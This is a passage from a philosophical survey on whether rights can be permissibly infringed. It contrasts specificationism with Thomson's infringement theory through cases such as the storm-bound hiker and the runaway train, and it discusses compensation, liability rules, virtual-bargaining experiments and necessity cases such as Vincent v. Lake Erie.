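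He is right about how people find out what rights there are. Thomson also relied on her judgments about the widgets and the sick child before concluding that claims can be overridden. But people can discover things in a different order from the one in which they explain them. A doctor infers an infection from a fever, even though the infection explains the fever. Similarly, Thomson can infer a claim from judgments about cases and still hold that the claim helps to explain why those judgments are true. Shafer-Landau would find this harder to say, because he thinks that the exceptions themselves come from weighing the owner's interests against other people's needs, so those interests and needs explain the verdict.

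Other specificationists accept this consequence. Christopher Wellman, in the 1995 article *On Conflicts between Rights*, grants that a right marks the relevant moral reasons without explaining them. Oberdiek says people argue towards rights and not from them, because a right is a conclusion about what is permissible, and using it as a premise would beg the question. He thinks phrases such as "the right to privacy" are useful placeholders that sum up some of the usual considerations, so that nobody has to begin every argument from scratch. Brink uses the same point against specificationism, arguing that people often appeal to a right to persuade someone who does not yet accept their conclusion, and that they can do this without circularity only if the right is contributory.

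Shafer-Landau counters that his own theory explains more than Thomson's. Someone who knows only that the owner has a claim and that there is a storm cannot tell from Thomson's theory of what a claim is whether the hiker may enter, whereas a specified right settles the matter once the facts are known. Soriano, who defends Thomson, objects that two of Shafer-Landau's three arguments for preferring specificationism to infringement theory conflict with each other. The argument about explanation is certainly in tension with Shafer-Landau's appeal to particularism, since specified rights are most convincing as explanations when their exceptions are few and general.

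The two sides also want different things from an explanation. For Thomson, a claim is one of the considerations that count toward a verdict on what someone may do, but it doesn't settle that verdict. A specified right does settle it, but isn't one of the considerations behind it. Someone at the cabin door in a storm wants a verdict. But if a bored walker asks why she should stay out on a mild afternoon, "it isn't yours" sounds like a reason and not just a restatement of the fact that she should stay out. Infringement theorists can accept that answer as a reason, while Oberdiek has to treat it as shorthand for other reasons.

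### Bad luck on the side track

A train with failed brakes is heading towards five people. The conductor can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one pedestrian who cannot get out of the way. If he may turn it, specificationists have to say that the pedestrian has no right that he not turn it. Infringement theorists find this hard to believe. She has threatened nobody and has not agreed to die, and if anyone has a right to life, she does. It seems strange that she could lose it because five strangers happen to be on another track.

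Shafer-Landau replies that the pedestrian has lost nothing. On his view, nobody ever had an unqualified right to life. All six people have always had the same right with the same exceptions, and one of those exceptions now covers the pedestrian's circumstances. He thinks the objection counts only against prima facie theorists, who have to say that she loses her full right when the five arrive. But his reply works only if the exceptions are part of the right itself. If they are conditions on having the right, as in the External-Condition Reply, then she does gain and lose it as strangers come and go.

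The objection can also be based on equality. The six people are equally innocent, so they should have the same right and therefore the same protection. If the right protects the five, it protects the pedestrian as well, but at least one of the six has to die. Shafer-Landau answers that the same right can protect people differently if their circumstances differ. Suppose two people have the same right not to be killed unless they credibly threaten to kill someone immediately. If one draws a loaded pistol and takes aim, others may kill him but not his companion.

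Specificationism does not by itself imply that the conductor may turn the train. Someone who thinks he must let it run on can write the exceptions so that rights protect the pedestrian but not the five. The theory is about the structure of rights, and Shafer-Landau thinks infringement theory and prima facie theory can each accommodate the same verdicts.

The pistol example shows that equal rights need not give equal protection in every situation. But it doesn't make the pedestrian's position seem any fairer because, unlike her, the gunman brought the exception on himself. Infringement theorists would say that he forfeited his claim. Shafer-Landau accepts this difference, but says that what people deserve does not determine everything that others may do to them, and that giving up specificationism would not make such cases any less tragic.

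If the conductor permissibly turns the train, the pedestrian dies whichever theory is correct, but the theories differ on how he has treated her. On infringement theory, he has killed someone who had a claim that he not kill her, while Shafer-Landau holds that he has not acted against any right she had.

### What is left to regret

Montague raises a related objection using one of Thomson's examples. A bystander will die without protein, so a rescuer breaks into a stranger's freezer and takes a steak. Montague argues that if the owner had no right to keep the steak in these circumstances, the rescuer has no basis for regret and nothing to explain to the owner. Yet taking the steak does seem morally regrettable to some degree.

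Shafer-Landau replies that specificationists can explain what is morally bad about taking the steak just as well as Montague can with an overridden prima facie right. Specificationists work out a right's exceptions by weighing many considerations. On Shafer-Landau's view, the outweighed considerations can still carry moral weight without amounting to a right against the rescuer. For example, the owner may have been saving the steak for a special dinner, and he may dislike having strangers in his kitchen.

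Brink is not persuaded that any account of this kind is satisfactory, and Kiesewetter's account of regret suggests why. He says that when someone justifiably breaks a promise, the regret that makes sense for her is about her own failure to do what she owed to another person. Anyone, including a passer-by, can regret that a stranger lost his dinner, so it is hard to see how the stranger's plans and preferences could give the rescuer anything more to regret.

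A specificationist might answer that the rescuer, unlike the passer-by, caused the loss. Bernard Williams observed that people regret a harm far more intensely if they caused it, even when they know they were not at fault. But causing a loss does not seem to be enough. The musicians who stop playing next door cause their neighbour to lose something he valued, and they may be sorry, but they did not owe it to him. To distinguish the rescuer from the musicians, Shafer-Landau needs the leftover considerations to connect the rescuer to the freezer's owner in particular, and considerations that did this would look very much like an overridden claim.

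Even so, regret gives infringement theory only limited support, and Thomson avoids relying on it. If someone negotiates a release in advance, she thinks he has nothing to regret except the expense. If he breaks a promise and nobody turns out to have lost anything, he should simply be relieved. She thinks remorse and guilt are clearly appropriate only when someone has caused harm and is also at fault, for instance because he could have asked for a release and did not try. A blameless person who causes an irreparable loss may lie awake regretting it, but Thomson doubts that he could rationally feel guilty. She also says we should be suspicious of any theory that depends on telling such similar feelings apart.

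### Botterell's defence and Oberdiek's reply

In 2008, the journal *Law and Philosophy* published an exchange about Oberdiek's earlier challenge to Thomson's case for permissible infringements. Botterell (2008) argued in *In Defence of Infringement* that Oberdiek's criticisms failed and that the category of permissible infringements was sound. Oberdiek maintained his position in his reply, *What's Wrong with Infringements (Insofar as Infringements Are Not Wrong)*.

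In his reply, Oberdiek noted that Thomson had once been a specificationist. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), she described the right to life as a right not to be killed unjustly, a view she later renounced. Oberdiek still describes the right this way. The description makes the difficulty about explanation especially clear, because nobody can tell whether a killing infringes this right without first deciding whether the killing is unjust.

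Oberdiek and Brink also disagree about how to describe constitutional rights. In the United States, a law that restricts a fundamental right usually must pass strict scrutiny, a test that requires it to serve a compelling state interest by the least restrictive means. Brink cites a survey of federal cases in which 30 per cent of the laws tested this way survived. He takes the test to mean that a government can sometimes permissibly infringe a constitutional right. Oberdiek would make the permissible limits part of the right, so that a law that passes the test does not infringe the right.

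Oberdiek admits that keeping constitutional rights general has some merit. Citizens who disagree about why free expression matters can still agree that it is a right, and a constitution needs that kind of common ground. But he thinks this agreement breaks down as soon as a court has to decide a controversial case, because the judges must then return to the contested reasons behind the right. This may be so, but it does not show which description of strict scrutiny is correct, since a court could uphold the same laws under either one.

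His idea that general rights are placeholders offers a better way to test the disagreement. If the owner's general right only sums up other considerations, it should have no force when those considerations are absent. Suppose the owner will never visit the cabin again and a demolition crew is coming next week. A walker would like to sit inside for an hour on a mild afternoon. She would not damage anything or disturb anyone, but it still seems she ought to ask.

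Infringement theorists can say that the owner's claim counts for something even when he has no other interest at stake. Oberdiek could reply that there are good general reasons for letting owners decide who enters their buildings, and that these apply even to a building nobody wants. But the same reasons apply during the storm. If the hiker's need merely outweighs them, Oberdiek would have to explain why the owner is left with no claim at all.

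## Does owing compensation show that a right was infringed?

Feinberg and Thomson both treat the hiker's debt to the owner as evidence that she infringed his right. Written out as a deduction, the reasoning is:

1. The hiker owes the owner compensation.
2. A person owes compensation only if she has infringed a right.
3. So the hiker infringed a right.

If she also acted permissibly, then people can permissibly infringe rights, and specificationism is false. Shafer-Landau calls (2) the *infringement thesis*, attributes it to both Feinberg and Thomson, and argues that it is false. But in *The Realm of Rights* Thomson relies only on the weaker premise that a surviving claim is the simplest explanation of what an infringer owes. A single debt that arises without an infringement would refute (2) but not Thomson's premise, since debts can arise in several ways and a surviving claim might still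 be the best explanation of the hiker's debt.

### Whether the hiker owes anything

Phillip Montague doubted that the hiker's debt was as obvious as Feinberg thought, in *Rights and Duties of Compensation* (1984) and again in his 1988 article. Nancy Davis, in *Rights, permission, and compensation* (1985), and Peter Westen responded, and Montague replied to both.

One reason for doubt is that the owner would have had to let the hiker in if he had been at home, so it may seem odd that he can charge her for the shelter. But someone can have a duty to provide a thing without having a duty to bear its cost. A pharmacist who lives above her shop may have to come down at midnight to give a dying man his medicine, but she can still charge him for it.

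In *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3*, a guest post on a libertarian blog, Frederick imagines an owner who is at home and shouts at the hiker to go away. Frederick thinks this owner acts wrongly and the hiker may force her way in. Afterwards, she owes him money for what she used, and he owes her an apology.

Westen relied on the law. Thomson reports that he quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who said that a person who takes someone else's property to save his own life has a defence to a charge of larceny but still has to pay the owner in a civil action. Westen described the taking as a noncriminal infringement of the owner's property rights. This is good evidence that the law makes such people pay, but weaker evidence about rights, because "infringement" is Westen's description of why payment is owed, and a specificationist could accept the legal rule but describe that reason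 differently.

Spafford rejects the *compensation thesis*, the view that whoever infringes a claim thereby acquires a special duty to make good at least part of the cost. The infringement thesis is the converse, that nobody owes compensation without having infringed a claim. Someone could accept either thesis and reject the other. If Spafford is right, the infringement thesis may still be true, but its defenders lose their usual reason for saying that the hiker owes anything.

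Shafer-Landau says that the hiker very likely does owe compensation, and he directs his main criticisms at the infringement thesis instead.

### The petrol station and the lawn

Shafer-Landau offers the counterexample of a driver who fills his car at a petrol station. The driver has to pay the owner, but he infringes none of the owner's rights by filling up. An infringement theorist might reply that the owner has a right that nobody take his petrol without paying. Shafer-Landau answers that this is a specified right, with an exception for people who pay. Anyone who accepts it can hardly object when a specificationist gives the cabin's owner a similar right.

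A better reply is that the driver owes the station owner a price, not compensation. The owner has a plain claim that strangers leave his petrol alone, and by opening the pumps he offers to release anyone who will pay the posted price. The driver accepts the offer, so he owes the price of a release. Thomson's widget manufacturer would also be buying a release if he paid company D $800 in advance. Nobody offered the hiker a release, so her debt must have some other source. The infringement theorist can then restrict (2) to cases like hers: a person owes someone compensation for a loss she imposed on him without his agreement only if she infringed his right.

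The petrol station is not a counterexample to the restricted thesis, but the thesis could still be false. Shafer-Landau points out that its defenders have not ruled out other explanations of why compensation is owed, such as a utilitarian one. Things would go very badly if people could generally take one another's possessions without permission or payment, and a rule against doing so might explain many debts, including the hiker's. He does not endorse utilitarianism, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say that only an infringement could explain the debt.

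A rule of this kind could explain why the hiker has to pay somebody, but it less easily explains why she would owe the money to the owner in particular. A fine paid to the mountain rescue service could also discourage casual break-ins, and an insurance fund could reassure cabin owners. A utilitarian might answer that paying the owner is the easiest way to do both. But if paying the rescue service did more good on some occasion, the hiker would owe the owner nothing, and most people would think that she still owed him for the window.

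In Shafer-Landau's other case, someone crosses a stranger's lawn to reach a child who is drowning next door. If infringement theorists are right about the cabin, the rescuer permissibly infringes a right of the lawn's owner, yet surely he owes no compensation. The infringement thesis allows for this, since it does not imply that every infringement creates a debt. But Shafer-Landau argues that if infringing a right is not enough to create a debt, some further factor must help to explain why the hiker owes one. He thinks a specificationist can appeal to that factor too, and leave infringement out of the explanation.

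Loss is the obvious further factor. Thomson says that nobody owes compensation where nobody has suffered harm or loss, and the rescuer did the lawn no harm. If he had trampled a bed of seedlings, he would presumably owe something for them. But loss alone does not explain the debt either. A shopkeeper loses customers when a better shop opens across the road, and his rival owes him nothing. The hiker caused a loss and, on Thomson's view, infringed a claim, and she seems to owe compensation only because she did both.

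Shafer-Landau can appeal to the loss, but he still has to explain how the owner of a broken window differs from the shopkeeper. The natural answer is that the owner had a right that others leave his window alone. A specificationist who wants to avoid that answer needs some other connection between the owner and his cabin that the storm does not remove.

### Liability without a broken duty

A theory of private law, the law that governs people's dealings with one another, may supply one. *Duties and Liabilities in Private Law* (Jaffey 2006) discusses a debt that arises even without a loss. If someone uses another person's property without permission, English law makes him pay a reasonable fee, roughly what the two might have agreed on beforehand. He has to pay even if he did no damage and the owner would neither have used the property nor hired it out.

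Lawyers usually regard the fee as a remedy for breaking the duty not to use other people's property. Jaffey thinks none of the standard explanations of this succeeds. Some lawyers say the fee makes up for the owner's lost chance to bargain, but the user could have left the property alone and paid nothing, so the owner was never entitled to a bargain. Others say it takes away a wrongdoer's profit, but then he would have to give up all of it, not just a share. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib argues that the user has broken a duty not to benefit from the property. Jaffey replies that a remedy should correct what a breach did to the owner, and this owner has lost nothing.

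Jaffey concludes that the fee does not depend on a broken duty. Owning a thing includes a right to the value of using it, so anyone who uses it without permission becomes liable for the part of his benefit that comes from the thing rather than from his own efforts. Jaffey calls this a *primary liability*, which means that one person will owe another something if a certain event happens, even though he had no duty to prevent it. For example, the recipient of a mistaken bank transfer has to return the money, although he did nothing to bring the transfer about and may not know of it.

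The mistaken transfer is a better counterexample to the original infringement thesis than the petrol case, because the recipient never agreed to a price. But it does not refute the restricted version, because the recipient did not impose the loss.

Jaffey treats the duty to stay out of someone's building and the liability to pay for using it as separate, and he holds that an emergency can remove the duty while leaving the liability. He explains *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910) this way. In that case, an American court found that a shipowner had acted prudently when his ship sheltered at a dock during a storm, but it made him pay for the damage to the dock. Jaffey's account implies that the hiker breaks no duty by entering the cabin but still has to pay for what she uses. This would give Shafer-Landau the connection he needs, because it distinguishes the cabin's owner from the shopkeeper, whose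 rival uses nothing that belongs to him.

Jaffey rejects the infringement theorist's explanation of the dock case, arguing that if the shipowner did exactly what he should have done, it would be unjust to make him pay on the ground that he did wrong. An infringement theorist can reply that she is claiming only that the shipowner failed to give the dock's owner something he owed, not that he acted wrongly. She denies that this failure settles what he ought to have done.

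Leo Boonzaier discusses the same assumption in a chapter of *New Directions in Private Law Theory*, edited by Bettini, Fischer and colleagues (2023). Many lawyers believe that every tort, or civil wrong, is a failure to do what one ought, often because they think that a duty to do something entails that one ought to do it. Boonzaier notes that someone could reject this entailment and still regard torts as breaches of duty. Thomson holds this position about claims, though Boonzaier does not adopt it himself.

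Boonzaier also argues against giving cases such as the dock a different justification from the rest of tort law. The shipowner has to pay for damage he caused, just as a careless driver does, whereas an insurer pays for a house fire it did nothing to start, and the recipient of a mistaken payment returns money he did nothing to obtain. Boonzaier makes this point against Weinrib, who explains the dock case as one of unjust enrichment, but it also bears on Jaffey's comparison with mistaken transfers, because the hiker's debt looks more like the driver's than the recipient's.

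Jaffey could answer that a primary liability can depend on what someone does, since using property is an action. But he has to distinguish using a thing from damaging it. He says that if a storm had blown a boat against the dock, the boat's owner would have to pay only if he had been careless, because he would not have used the dock. The hiker did use the cabin, so she owes a fee, and Jaffey thinks the fee should normally cover any damage done during the use. In the dock case he would set the fee at the dock owner's loss, which makes it hard to tell apart from compensation.

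Some overrides involve no use of property. Suppose the person who kicks A in the shin to save four lives breaks one of A's bones. If he should pay A's medical bill, it would be strange to call the payment a fee for using A's shin. An infringement theorist can explain compensation for the injury and for the broken window in the same way.

Jaffey's account also leaves out the other half of Thomson's evidence, the need to ask for a release. If the emergency means that the sick child's parent no longer has a duty to stay off the land, the landowner has nothing to release him from. Jaffey could say that asking is a courtesy, or a way of settling the fee in advance. But if the parent could easily telephone the landowner first, driving over the plantings without calling seems worse than discourteous.

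### A right to be left alone or paid

Another proposal keeps the idea of a duty but changes its content. In a 2012 chapter on property, Gerald Gaus suggested that in the storm the owner's right becomes a *liability-right*, which Frederick describes as a right that the hiker not raid the cabin without compensating him. If she raids it and pays, she has given the owner everything he had a right to. Robert Keeton's 1959 article *Conditional Fault in the Law of Torts* made a similar proposal about the dock case. The shipowner was not at fault for staying at the dock, but he would have been at fault for staying without paying.

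The proposal explains why the hiker owes compensation without supposing that the hiker infringed a right, but it is much less plausible as an account of property in general. If owners only ever had a right to be left alone or paid, a burglar who faced no emergency could take the cabin's furniture, leave its full value in cash, and infringe no right. Thomson's example of a manufacturer who would rather pay than miss a day at the beach raises the same difficulty for promises.

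A specificationist can avoid this by saying that only serious need allows the hiker to pay instead of staying out. Thomson anticipates this combination of the two conditions, but she replies only by asking whether absolute claims weren't supposed to simplify the theory of rights. That is a fair question for someone who values absolute claims for their simplicity, but it does little to show that the combined version is false.

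Frederick objects more directly that the hiker owes the owner amends *because* she wronged him by acting against his right, even though she was permitted to. On the liability-right theory, she does not wrong him if she pays, so she has nothing to make amends for. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, whose view Chapman summarises, similarly thinks that a justified invasion of the cabin upsets a moral balance that only compensation can restore.

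Mark Friedman, a reader of the post, was not convinced. He imagined a hiker who later contacts the owner and offers him $1,000, which leaves him satisfied and even pleased, and asked in what sense she has wronged him. Frederick replied that the two theories differ about the time before she pays. On Frederick's view, the owner who discovers the broken window already knows that someone has wronged him, and the payment puts this right. On the liability-right theory, the owner can't yet know whether he has been wronged, because that depends on whether the hiker eventually pays.

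Timing creates a worse difficulty for specificationists, who hold that every infringement is wrong. Suppose the hiker enters the cabin intending to pay, but an avalanche kills her on the way down and her estate has no money. She has used the cabin without paying, so she has infringed the liability-right, and on their view her entry was wrong. But the avalanche cannot have made it wrong for her to take shelter three days earlier. The case of a hiker who has no money to begin with is even stranger, since she could respect the owner's right only by staying outside.

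| What the hiker does after sheltering | Infringement theory | Primary liability | A right not to be used without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the owner | Infringed a claim by entering, then made amends | Broke no duty by entering, and has met her liability | Infringed nothing |
| Could pay but refuses | Entered permissibly, but acts wrongly by not paying | Entered permissibly, but acts wrongly by not paying | Infringed the right by using the cabin without paying |
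| Dies penniless before she can pay | Entered permissibly, and the debt remains unpaid | Entered permissibly, and the debt remains unpaid | Infringed the right, so her entry was wrong |

Frederick reports Christopher Wellman as answering that a poor hiker gives the owner a "latent" right to compensation. She may use the cabin without paying, but she must pay if she ever can. Frederick compares this to the extra circles that astronomers added to planetary orbits to save the theory that everything moves in circles around the earth. Friedman thought the charge unfair, because specificationists start from one idea, that a person who acts permissibly infringes nobody's rights, and apply it to each case as it arises.

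Friedman is right that the additions have a common motive. But if the hiker may enter whether or not she ever pays, the owner has two separate rights: a right to exclude her except in emergencies, and a right to payment that arises when someone uses that exception. The specificationist then has to explain why using the exception creates a debt, which is what the liability-right was meant to explain.

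### Whether willingness to pay is enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why people should not be free to cross the boundaries set by others' rights as long as they pay compensation. Part of his answer, which Friedman quotes, is that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means". People would know that others could use them this way, and that knowledge is itself a burden. No payment can compensate for some injuries, and a person who crosses a boundary often can't be sure he will be able to pay. Nozick also pointed out that if compensation only covers the loss, the taker keeps the whole gain, whereas an owner who can refuse can bargain for a share of it.

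These are good reasons for rejecting a general permission to take and pay, but several of them also apply to the hiker. She uses the owner's property for her own ends without asking, and she may not know what the furniture is worth or whether she can afford it. Her break-in is permissible because she would otherwise die. Even a hiker who secretly intends never to pay may take shelter. She will act wrongly later by not paying, but it would be odd to conclude that she must freeze.

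Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced the standard terms for this contrast in a 1972 article. A *property rule* protects a thing if anyone who wants it must first get the owner's agreement, at whatever price the owner will accept. A *liability rule* protects it if others may take or damage it without the owner's agreement, provided they pay a price set by someone else, such as a court. In these terms, a property rule protects the cabin on a mild afternoon and a liability rule protects it during the storm.

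Courts sometimes apply a liability rule when nobody's life is at stake. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), balls from a village cricket ground kept landing on a neighbouring property. The English Court of Appeal let the cricket continue but ordered the club to pay damages. In a later case, a judge let the Royal Air Force keep training pilots at an airfield because the public interest required it, but awarded a neighbour damages for the noise. The UK Supreme Court approved this approach in *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014). It held that a judge may refuse to stop a nuisance (a serious interference with someone's use of their land) if the public benefits from the activity.

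Calabresi and Melamed explained decisions like these in economic terms. Boonzaier objects that the judges often had other reasons, which he traces to Baron Bramwell, a Victorian judge who called a law bad if it "for the public benefit, inflicts loss on an individual without compensation". Bramwell's principle is about fairness to the individual and does not depend on efficiency.

The distinction between property rules and liability rules does not resolve the dispute about infringement. An infringement theorist can say that the airfield infringes the neighbour's claim to reasonable quiet every time a jet takes off, and that the damages compensate him for it, while a specificationist can say that he only ever had a right to quiet or money. The two agree about what the Air Force may do and what it has to pay, and they could also agree about which rule protects the neighbour.

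### Virtual bargaining

Whichever theory is correct, people might accept taking property without consent more readily than Nozick did. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested when people will accept using someone's property without permission for a large benefit. They propose that people sometimes decide whether to break a rule by *virtual bargaining*, imagining whether everyone affected would agree to break it if they could negotiate.

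In the main story, a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the front door blue, spilling bleach on the lawn or demolishing the house. The researchers recruited 360 people online and divided them into six groups of 60. Each of five groups read about one offer, of $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million. The sixth group read a version in which the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son if Hank refused. Participants judged whether ten kinds of damage would be morally acceptable, then said how much Hank should give the neighbour if he had gone ahead. Another 100 people estimated how much money Hank would demand to let the stranger do the same things to Hank's own property.

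Participants were more likely to accept the damage when the stranger offered more, and less likely when an owner would demand more for it. In a regression on the logarithms of both amounts, the coefficients were 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the demand (p < 0.0001 for each). But 59.7 per cent of participants rejected every case they saw. Both effects remained when the researchers analysed only the other 123 people. The story gives Hank no chance to ask the neighbour first, so some of those who rejected every case may have thought he should have asked.

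When participants said how much Hank should give the neighbour, many chose half of the money. Others chose roughly what an owner would demand for the damage, or the whole sum when the offer was less than that. Half of $1 million is far more than it costs to repaint a front door, so the participants who chose it were giving the neighbour more than compensation for the loss. An even split is closer to Jaffey's fee, which gives the owner a share of the benefit, and it would also answer Nozick's complaint that the taker keeps the entire gain.

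A second experiment tested whether people cared only about doing the most good with the money. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he picked from the phone book and cannot contact. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone else repainted by mistake. Of the 163 people whose answers the researchers kept, 42.3 per cent said Hank should accept and give some of the money to Steve alone, while 41.7 per cent said he should refuse. About 10 per cent wanted him to pay both Steve and Carol, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol. Only 1.8 per cent thought he should give the money to charity.

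Steve and Carol suffer the same kind of loss, so participants who wanted to pay only Steve were not responding to loss alone. They seem to have thought that Hank owed Steve something because he painted Steve's house. This is evidence against the simplest utilitarian explanation of the debt. It does not favour infringement theory over its other rivals, because Hank also used Steve's property, and someone who believed in liability-rights would want him to pay Steve too.

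The last pair of experiments varied the neighbour's character. Some participants read that he was reasonable and would probably agree to have his house painted if it left him better off. Others read that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse even then. In the first of the two experiments, with 145 usable answers, participants more often chose the option of accepting the money and sharing it when the neighbour was reasonable, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers repeated the study with 582 usable answers and found a clear difference in the same direction (χ² = 60.7, p < 0.001).

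This result is equally hard to explain whether people think of property as protected by a liability rule or by a strict property rule. Under a liability rule, Hank could pay an unreasonable neighbour just as fair a price as a reasonable one, and under a strict property rule, neither neighbour has actually agreed. Many participants seem to have cared whether the neighbour would agree. Levine and colleagues do not claim that everyone reasons this way. They suggest that those who always refused might be following a strict rule or picturing an owner who would be outraged.

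Virtual bargaining explains judgments about offers of money better than it explains the cabin case. The hiker may shelter in the cabin even if its owner is a miser, whatever the owner would have agreed to. Most participants also thought that Hank could damage his neighbour's property to save his son. The researchers did not test a case in which the son was in danger and the neighbour was unreasonable. If people still approved when they knew the neighbour would refuse, that would suggest that in emergencies they respond to the need itself and not to an imagined bargain.

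## How the law treats necessity

The philosopher Jules Coleman compared Feinberg's cabin with *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the American case about a ship that battered a dock in a storm. If the comparison is sound, a court has decided that a person can act properly and still have to pay for the property she used. Christie (2006) argues in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* that the comparison is bad and that the court decided much less than that.

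Lawyers call these cases of *necessity*. *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights* (Cohan, 2007) explains that in *private necessity*, someone uses or damages another person's property to protect himself or some other individual. In *public necessity*, the aim is to protect the community, for instance from a spreading fire. In the United States, people who act from private necessity usually have to pay for the damage, and governments that act from public necessity usually do not.

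### Five hundred dollars for a dock

The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) gave the facts of *Vincent* as follows. The steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth on November 27, 1905, when a storm came up from the northeast. By ten at night, when the crew finished unloading, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour. They signalled for a tug, but none could come. They could have cast off and let the ship drift, but they kept her tied up and replaced any line that chafed or broke, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing her against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, alleging negligence, and a jury awarded them $500.

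The court rejected the allegation of negligence. One witness thought that the crew could have hauled the ship into a slip, risking nothing worse than a soft, muddy bank. But he had not been in Duluth that night, and the majority held that the crew had shown ordinary prudence, which was all that was required. The majority still upheld the award, because the crew had saved the ship by holding her, "deliberately and by their direct efforts", where she would damage the dock.

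The majority used imaginary cases to show where liability stops. If the storm had disabled the Reynolds as she came into harbour and thrown her against the dock, her owner would have owed nothing. (The House of Lords had decided a similar case in 1877, when a dock's owners sued for more than £2,800 for damage done by an abandoned ship and lost.) But if the crew had taken a valuable cable from the dock to moor the ship, the cable's owner could surely have recovered its value, however good the crew's reason for taking it.

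Justice Lewis dissented, and one colleague joined him. He pointed out that the ship was lawfully at the dock under a contract when the storm broke. He also read the majority as conceding that the company would have owed nothing if the first lines had held, or if the master had used the heavier ones from the start. In his view, replacing the lines could not change anyone's legal position, and a person who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners takes the risk of storms.

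Lewis found a real weakness in the majority's reasoning, because the ship would have done the same damage whichever ropes held it. The majority could have answered that the crew chose to keep the ship tied up, since they could have cast off at any time. But that answer would make the company liable even if the original lines had held, which the majority never said. The contract also makes the case less like the cabin case, because the dock's owners could have charged more to cover the risk of storms, while the cabin's owner never had any dealings with the hiker.

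### A sloop on Lake Champlain

Two years earlier, in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (Munson, 1908), the Vermont Supreme Court considered what a dock's owner may do about an uninvited boat. According to the complaint, Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children in November 1904 when a sudden storm put them all in danger. He tied his sloop to a dock on Putnam's island. Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family.

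Putnam argued that Ploof had no case even if all of this was true. The court disagreed, holding that necessity can justify an entry onto land that would otherwise be a trespass, and that this applies "with special force to the preservation of human life". A jury then found for Ploof, and the Vermont Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910), less than a month after the Minnesota decision.

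Thomson argues that her landowner could still have a claim that the parent stay off his land, even though he may not stop the parent from driving a sick child across it. Similarly, Putnam might have had a claim that Ploof keep away from the dock, while Ploof had a claim that Putnam leave the sloop alone. But the Vermont court treated a necessary entry as no trespass at all, rather than as a breach of duty for a good reason.

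The court did not say whether Ploof would have had to pay for damaging the dock. The Minnesota majority said two years later that he would have, but neither court was deciding a claim against Ploof for dock damage.

### Incomplete privilege

Francis Bohlen, an American legal scholar, gave this position its usual name, *incomplete privilege*, in a 1926 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Someone who shelters on another person's property in an emergency has an incomplete privilege because the owner has to let her in but can recover the cost of any damage. A burglar has no privilege to enter, so the owner may keep him out and sue him for the damage. A person who injures an attacker in self-defence has a complete privilege, so the attacker may neither resist nor collect compensation.

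Bohlen noticed that the law can give even a wrongdoer some protection from danger. A railway company may not throw a stowaway off an express train at fifty miles an hour. A captain may not make a stowaway walk the plank in mid-ocean, though he could order him down the same plank if it led to a dock.

The American Law Institute, a private body whose *Restatements* summarise the law for judges, adopted the idea in 1934 and widened it in 1965. Section 197 of the 1965 version, which Cohan quotes in full, lets a person enter someone else's land if doing so is, or reasonably appears to be, necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. If she enters for her own benefit or a third person's, she must pay for any harm she does, unless the landowner's wrongful or careless conduct caused the danger. Section 263 sets a parallel rule for movable goods.

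Feinberg's hiker could therefore break the window under section 197 and burn the furniture under section 263, but would have to pay for both. She could do so even if the storm later veered away, because section 197 requires only that the danger reasonably appear to exist. The 1965 version allows people to break into dwellings, which the 1934 version did not, but it requires a stronger reason than for breaking into other buildings. It also lets the person in danger use reasonable force against an owner who resists.

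*Rossi v. Del Duca*, a Massachusetts case that Cohan describes, bears on what kind of permission this is. A large dog chased a girl into a field behind the defendant's house, where his own dog attacked her. The law made owners pay for injuries their dogs caused unless the victim was trespassing. The court relied on the Restatement's rule and held that the girl had been entitled to enter, so she could recover. If she had still had a duty to stay off the field, even one she could permissibly break, the court might have called her a trespasser with a good reason. Its reasoning better fits Jaffey's view that an emergency removes the duty and leaves only a liability to pay.

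Other lawyers describe the same rule differently. According to *The Doctrine of Incomplete Privilege*, a comment in the *Alberta Law Review*, Americans hold that an act done out of necessity is still essentially a trespass, and that the owner can sue over it if it causes damage. Cohan uses the phrase "violation of property rights" in the title of an article about lawful acts. Infringement theorists and their opponents can each find judges and scholars who use the same language they do.

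### Why a prudent shipowner should pay

In *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, Keating (2005) considers three possible grounds for the company's debt: the dock owners' property right, the company's unjust enrichment, and the wrong the company would commit by not paying.

On the property explanation, the dock owners' right to exclude the ship survived the storm, too weak to make the ship leave but strong enough to require payment. Keating replies that the right to exclude is only prima facie and that necessity extinguishes it. *Ploof* partly supports him, because Putnam had to pay for trying to exclude the sloop. Another difficulty is that in *Vincent* nobody in Duluth had told the Reynolds to leave. According to the company, the dock's owners had even chosen where the ship should moor.

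An infringement theorist would do better to appeal to a different part of ownership, the claim that others not damage one's property. Someone who lets a ship unload at his dock does not obviously waive that claim. The claim also fits the majority's hypothetical cases. The crew of the Reynolds knowingly held the ship against the dock, whereas if a storm throws a disabled ship against it, nobody has done anything to the dock. Keating's objection to a surviving right to exclude does not apply to this version of the infringement view.

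The second explanation comes from the law of restitution, which makes people give up gains they ought not to keep. Dennis Klimchuk's *Necessity and Restitution* (2002) considers the case in these terms. Because casting off was too dangerous, the company gained a great deal by staying at the dock, and the majority said that it had preserved the ship at the dock's expense.

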